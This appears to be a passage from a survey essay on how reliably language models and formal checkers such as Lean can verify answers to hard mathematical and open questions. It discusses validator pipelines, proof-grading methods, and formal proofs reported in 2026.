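| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.461 | 0.529 | 0.493 | 30.5% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's confidence ranked its answers to the specialist questions worse than chance. With 200 questions, its true AUROC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.49. But its confidence was hardly informative on the easier sets either, so this model is weak evidence that harder questions make a good signal uninformative. The first three rows are better evidence, but the models made so few mistakes on MedQA (10 to 26 each) that the high values there are imprecise.

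In their main experiment, She et al. used Qwen2.5-32B and measured confidence from the probability of the answer's first token. The AUROC of this signal fell from 0.781 on MedQA to 0.506 on MedXpertQA. Smaller tests in the same paper gave 0.45 and 0.39 on MedXpertQA, so it is unclear whether the signal is below chance there. Agreement among five samples was also close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.522.

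Lucky guesses explain part of that result, as they did for Gemma-3-12B on GPQA Diamond. The model was right on 14.8% of the specialist questions, which have ten options, so it may have solved only about 5% and guessed the rest. If so, no confidence signal could have an AUROC above about 0.68. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was right on 41%, which gives a limit of about 0.92 by the same calculation, so lucky guesses can't explain its AUROC of 0.408.

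These results are a reasonable warning for mathematics, but a poor basis for predicting specific figures there. A specialist medical question often depends on a fact the model doesn't know, and no amount of calculation will reveal that it is missing, whereas the steps of a mathematical solution can contradict each other. Trace confidence also covers thousands of tokens instead of a single rating or option letter. Finally, the AUROC values compare answers to different questions, so they don't show whether confidence can pick the best of several solutions to one hard problem.

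### Hard for whom

Every result in this section comes from problems with known answers. The studies call a problem hard if people rated it as hard, if it needs specialist knowledge, or if the models they tested often failed. These definitions can pick out different problems. Bao and colleagues found that the share of models that failed a problem had a correlation with human-derived difficulty of only 0.354 on HARP and 0.535 on E2H-AMC.

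Success from level 3 to level 5 of MATH therefore doesn't establish how well a verifier works on problems that humans can't check. The robot problem was nominally hard, but training on an easy problem could have taught the verifier to detect the error. A research problem may depend on a step with no easy counterpart, and nobody could tell from the verifier's score whether it had assessed that step correctly.

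Which problems count as hard has also changed. The 7-billion-parameter Llemma models of 2024 solved 12% to 16% of the level 4 and 5 problems with a single answer. GPT-OSS-20B, which isn't among the strongest models of late 2026, solves 92.8% of all MATH-500 problems with a single answer. Most of those problems are in the easiest band for current models, so results on them are little evidence of what happens in the hardest one.

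It is also unclear in which direction the old results are wrong. The scores of o3 suggest that stronger verifiers lose less accuracy on hard problems, but stronger generators make errors that are harder to detect. Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiment used a verifier with 26 billion parameters and a generator with 1.7 billion, but the developer of the most capable model has no stronger model to check it with. A fairer test would pair a frontier generator with a verifier of about the same ability, on problems that both usually get wrong.

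## Proofs and open questions without an answer key

On research-level questions, nobody can mark answers right or wrong, so developers have no labels for training a verifier or calibrating trace confidence. Majority voting is also hard to apply, because two proofs of the same theorem rarely match. A user could ask only whether the theorem is true and count the yeses, but the result would mostly reflect views in the training text, and expert opinion can be wrong. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 2026, a conjecture that certain logic problems take exponentially long to solve. Many computer scientists had relied on that conjecture, so a vote taken beforehand would probably have returned the wrong answer.

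### Five hundred unsolved questions

In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models can check answers to questions that have no answer key. They started with about 3 million unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, and used rules about age, views and votes to cut these to 33,916. Language models then removed questions that seemed vague or easy, which left 7,685, and human reviewers chose the final 500. Many call for mathematical proofs, while others are about history or the title of a half-remembered novel. Some may be unsolved only because few people have tried to answer them.

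The checkers, which Nie and colleagues call validators, are general models given prompts but no training for the task. The researchers compared designs on 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test with known answers. OpenAI's o3 correctly answered about 20% of the questions but correctly judged 65% of other models' answers, which the researchers take as a sign that checking is easier than answering.

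Those two percentages aren't comparable, because a validator can score well without checking anything. In the sample that Nie and colleagues used to compare designs, only 13% of the answers were right, so a validator that rejected every answer would have been correct 87% of the time. Precision is more informative, and so is recall (the share of right answers that the validator accepts).

Their main design is a pipeline with three stages:

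1. The model infers from the answer what the question must have been and compares that with the real question.
2. It looks for factual, arithmetic and logical errors.
3. It judges whether the answer is accurate and complete.

Each stage collects three verdicts, and an answer advances only if all three are positive. The strictest version runs the pipeline with both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and requires both to accept. The counts in this table are calculated from the paper's percentages.

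| Validator | Answers accepted | Right answers among them | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, simple prompt | 445 | 59 | 13% | 91% | 22% |
| o3, simple prompt | 246 | 51 | 21% | 78% | 58% |
| o3, pipeline | 71 | 22 | 31% | 34% | 82% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, pipeline | 40 | 16 | 40% | 24.6% | 85% |
| Reject everything | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0% | 87% |

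With the simple prompt, Claude's approval was no evidence that an answer was right, because its precision was no higher than the share of right answers in the sample. The best pipeline's precision was three times that share, but most of the answers it accepted were still wrong, and it rejected three quarters of the right ones. More checking didn't reliably help. When o3 gave five verdicts per stage instead of three, precision fell from 31% to 26% and recall from 34% to 25%.

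The simple validators also favored answers from their own and related models. Gemini overrated its own answers most, OpenAI's models overrated each other's, and Claude overrated everyone's. The o3 pipeline removed most of this bias on the exam. Without that pipeline, a ranking of models could depend on which model judged them, and each of four answer models came first under at least one validator.

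### What people found in the accepted answers

Nie and colleagues then had eight models answer the 500 unsolved questions and ran the o3 pipeline on their answers. It accepted at least one answer to 144 of them. Experts and some of the people who asked the questions checked the accepted answers to 91 of these, and found that 10 of the 91 questions had a correct answer.

That is a precision of 11%, compared with 31% on the exam. The true figure could be higher, because wrong answers are easier to refute than right ones are to confirm, so the checked answers were disproportionately wrong. The share would be 7% if none of the other 53 questions had a right answer and 44% if all of them did. A lower base rate of right answers on unsolved questions could also explain part of the drop.

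However, the validator's error rate on the hard exam was a poor guide to what it did on the unsolved questions. It accepted 11% of the wrong answers on the exam, but on the unsolved questions it accepted only 5% of *all* answers from the four models that took part in both tests. One possible reason is that more of the answers to the unsolved questions were visibly incomplete.

Some bias toward related models may also have remained. Among the accepted answers that people checked, 7 of 85 from OpenAI's models were right, compared with 4 of 21 from other companies' models. With so few right answers, the difference could easily be due to chance.

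The wrong answers often cited publications that don't exist. The validators missed these because they couldn't search the web. A program that looked up every reference would have caught many of them without assessing the argument.

### Grading proofs and comparing them

*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways for a language model to choose among several proofs. In grading, the model scores each proof separately, usually several times, and the proof with the highest average score wins. In comparing, the model reads two proofs at a time and picks the better one, and a tournament of these comparisons decides the winner.

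Which method did better depended on the model and the set of problems, and the sets were small. One had 29 problems, only 14 of which had a correct proof among the candidates. Grading each proof repeatedly helped, up to about 32 gradings per proof. Averaging the scores of different judges generally did no better than using the best judge alone.

The methods differ more in how many model calls they need. With 256 candidate proofs, comparing every pair takes 32,640 calls, and grading every proof 32 times takes 8,192. A knockout tournament takes 255, but a single bad comparison can eliminate a good proof. Mahdavi and colleagues combined the methods by running a knockout until 16 proofs were left and then grading each one 32 times, which takes 240 + 512 = 752 calls.

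On final-answer problems, the combined method did clearly better than majority voting and at least as well as comparing alone. There is much less evidence on proofs. On one problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which the open model GPT-OSS-120B could only sometimes solve, the combined method chose a correct proof half the time, while a smaller-scale baseline never did.

A judge may score well on a set of graded proofs without assessing their reasoning. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a rule that marked a proof wrong if the problem contained the word "triangle". It marked any other proof right only if the proof contained three hyphens in a row. The rule was right 65% of the time on a published test set, more often than GPT-4.1. It worked because models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, separate sections with hyphens.

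### What training changed in a proof judge

Mahdavi and colleagues added a second test to detect such shortcuts, using solutions to 19 hard problems with numerical answers. Half of the solutions to each problem ended in the right answer and half in a wrong one, so a judge could not tell them apart by topic or writing style. A judge that follows the mathematics should rarely accept a solution with a wrong final answer.

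They trained a 30-billion-parameter judge by reinforcement learning on about 3,000 proofs graded by people, rewarding it for agreeing with the grades. This table shows its results before and after training, and the untrained model's results under a stricter prompt. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's precision and recall. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Precision on proofs | Recall on proofs | Right final answers accepted | Wrong final answers accepted |
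|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, ordinary prompt | 22.9 | 100.0 | 67 | 44 |
| Trained, ordinary prompt | 54.0 | 94.6 | 17 | 10 |
| Untrained, strict prompt | 57.6 | 87.1 | 16 | 8 |

Training more than doubled the judge's precision on proofs, but its precision on final answers rose only from 60.4% to 62.6%, which is within the normal variation between runs. The judge accepted far fewer wrong answers after training, but its acceptance of right ones fell almost as sharply. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that it learned to detect faults of style, such as missing justifications, and became better calibrated without getting better at following the mathematics.

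The third row supports that explanation, because asking the untrained model to be stricter had about the same effect. A strict judge may also reject right answers that come with poor reasoning, which would explain some of the low acceptance in the third column, but not why the judge still accepted about one wrong answer in ten.

Stronger judges make such errors too. Mahdavi and colleagues asked GPT-5 to judge 48 proofs for the two hardest problems in their olympiad set. All 48 had critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven. (They describe this as 87.2% accuracy, but 41 out of 48 is 85.4%.) Taking a majority of five verdicts didn't fix this, and neither did giving GPT-5 a correct solution for comparison. The proofs came from a much weaker model, whose errors should have been easier to detect.

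### Proofs that a computer can check

Formal proof checking replaces the judge with a program that applies fixed rules. For example, the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even becomes the formal statement that if a = m + m and b = n + n for some whole numbers m and n, then a + b = k + k for some whole number k. The proof supplies k = m + n and names the rules of arithmetic that turn (m + m) + (n + n) into (m + n) + (m + n). In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks that every rule exists and applies.

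*Lean* (Subramanian, 2026) describes this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The kernel applies the same rules whether a proof came from a professor or from an unreliable model's millionth attempt. Because it almost never accepts an invalid proof, the base-rate effect nearly disappears. Even if only one candidate in a million is valid, one that passes is almost certainly valid. The kernel's weakness is that it rejects a sound argument written in ordinary prose until someone translates it into a formal proof.

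In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI used this method on a problem that had been open since the 1970s. The determinant of a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad − bc. The *permanent* is the same expression with only plus signs, ad + bc. Fast methods exist for computing the determinant of larger matrices, but nobody had found one for the permanent. The two companies' models produced a proof that no such method exists, at least among those that use only additions and multiplications. This result is known as VP ≠ VNP.

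Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, sets out the details in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). VP contains the families of polynomials that reasonably small algebraic circuits can compute. An algebraic circuit is a sequence of additions and multiplications that can reuse earlier results. VNP contains certain very large sums of polynomials in VP, and the permanent is one of its hardest members. Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent of an n × n matrix needs a circuit of size at least 2^(c·(log n)^(4/3)) for some positive constant c. A polynomial such as n^5 equals 2^(5·log n), with the logarithm in base 2, and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows any multiple of log n, so no polynomial number of operations is enough to compute the permanent.

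Testing examples could never prove this, because the theorem covers every possible circuit. Both companies published Lean versions, which Aaronson thinks provide much more certainty than mathematicians normally require of a journal paper. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's version passed three independently written checkers. Passing them is much stronger evidence than agreement between the two companies' models, since different models share errors, and Aaronson notes that the two proofs seem to use similar techniques.

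Translating a proof into Lean used to take experts years, but models now do much of this work. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes how Claude formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. People can therefore realistically ask for a formal check of many mathematical claims, though not of answers to other kinds of questions, such as the title of a novel they half remember.

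### Whether the statement says what was meant

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to decide whether that statement expresses the original claim. In the earlier counting problem, 400 positive whole numbers below 1,000 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. Someone could mistakenly formalize the condition as "not divisible by both 2 and 5", which excludes only the multiples of 10. Lean would then accept a valid proof that the answer is 900.

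In a research result, such a mistake could be hidden in a definition. VP ≠ VNP, for example, concerns circuits that can reuse results. Computing x⁸ takes three multiplications with reuse (x², x⁴, x⁸) and seven without. If a formal definition accidentally ruled out reuse, the theorem would cover only a weaker kind of computation, and the kernel could not detect the difference. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that, according to Anthropic's own documentation, Lean checks the statements in the formal files but not whether they match the paper.

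A proof about software can also leave out properties that matter. A presentation by Lean (2026) describes an AI that rewrote the compression program zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. A program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy that theorem, so the theorem doesn't establish that the new version saves space or produces files that other programs can open. The new version also passed zlib's tests, which can cover properties the theorem leaves out.

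The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is a good example of how to check a statement. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude and released it on November 20, 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean. The organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it the next day. menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* lists four things they checked:

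1. The formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis correctly.
2. The code compiles.
3. The theorem it proves is the expected one.
4. The proof is valid.

The first check was easier than for many new results because Mathlib already had a standard definition of the hypothesis. Whoever wrote that definition had no part in the proof. According to ASCII.jp's *Anthropicの数学者、AIとリーマン予想を証明か*, two separate comparison tools confirmed that the proved statement matched the definition.

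A Lean file can also compile while assuming what it is supposed to prove. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, therefore checked which assumptions the proof used and found only Lean's three standard ones, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). He also checked whether the proof could be used to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. This test is useful for any formal statement, because a mistaken definition would probably make some of those derivations fail.

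The kernel itself could contain a bug. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Two of the checkers used for the Riemann hypothesis came with formal proofs that they can't accept an invalid proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The checkers also worked from an exported copy of the proof that couldn't run code, so nothing in the original files could interfere with them. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* points out that some AI safety proposals now rely on Lean, so these precautions matter beyond mathematics.

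A correct proof may not be understandable. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof would run to about 60,000 pages in ordinary prose. A user who needs only the theorem can rely on it now, but a mathematician who wants to use the proof's ideas elsewhere will have to wait for a readable version.

### A procedure for claims nobody can check directly

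These results suggest a five-step procedure. Researchers have tested most of the steps separately, but apparently not the whole procedure on open questions.

| Step | Tested? | Result or main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Seek a formal or executable check | Yes | Very reliable if the statement is right; many claims can't be formalized |
| 2. Split the claim into checkable parts | Partly | Fewer wrong proofs accepted, but many more right ones rejected |
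| 3. Use independent verifiers | Yes | Modest gains at best, because verifiers share errors |
| 4. Plant known errors | Only indirectly | Judges accept some proofs already known to be wrong |
| 5. Abstain when signals conflict | Yes, on questions with known answers | Fewer errors, but many questions left unanswered |

Suppose a model writes a 40-page proof that a scheduling program always finishes a set of jobs in at most 1.5 times the shortest possible time. The user first asks for a Lean version and reads the formal statement closely. A failed translation is only weak evidence against the claim. The user can still run the program on every small set of jobs and compare its schedules with the best ones, which a computer can find by trying every possible schedule. One schedule that takes 1.6 times as long as the best one refutes the claim, although no number of successes proves it.

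The second step is to split the proof into, say, twelve lemmas, which are smaller results that together imply the main one. Lean can check this implication by treating the lemmas as assumptions, even if nobody has formalized their proofs yet. Perhaps the model can formalize the proofs of five lemmas and ordinary software can repeat the calculations in four others, leaving three that need judgment.

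A rejected lemma should prompt a closer look, not rejection of the whole proof. When Mahdavi and colleagues had a model judge proofs step by step and accept only those with no rejected step, precision rose but recall and accuracy fell considerably. Under that rule, a judge that wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps would reject 46% of sound twelve-step proofs if its mistakes were independent.

For the three remaining lemmas, the user asks two verifiers from different companies, neither of which wrote the proof or sees the other's verdict. The user accepts a proof only if both verifiers do. Nie and colleagues got their best result with this rule, where adding Gemini to o3 raised precision but lowered recall. Averaging scores is less promising, because the ensembles of Mahdavi and colleagues rarely beat the best single judge.

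The fourth step measures how reliable those verdicts are on this kind of material. The user takes established proofs of lemmas from the same field, plants an error in each of 20 copies, for instance by dropping a necessary condition, and mixes the altered proofs with sound ones. Some of the sound proofs should take an unusual route, since verifiers often reject valid work in an unfamiliar form. A verifier that accepts many of the altered proofs is too unreliable to use.

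A verifier that catches all 20 planted errors could still have a true miss rate as high as 14%. If it catches all 60 in a set of 60, that limit falls to about 5%. Planted errors may also be easier to find than the ones models make. The user can reduce this problem by including real failed proofs, like the 48 that Mahdavi and colleagues gave to GPT-5.

Suppose one verifier catches 18 of the 20 planted errors and rejects lemma 7, while the other catches 11 and accepts the lemma. The user should treat the main claim as unproved and ask an expert to examine lemma 7, which might be only two of the original 40 pages. If the expert can't settle it either, the claim stays unproved, however confident the model was when it wrote the proof.

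The model that writes the proof can also decline to answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough might also mean AI is getting better* describes a Stanford mathematician who had OpenAI test each new reasoning model on the same unsolved problem. The earlier models gave wrong solutions, but in July 2025 an experimental one reported that it couldn't solve the problem. The same model also gave no answer to the hardest problem of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Two cases are too few to estimate how often the model would still present a wrong proof as correct.
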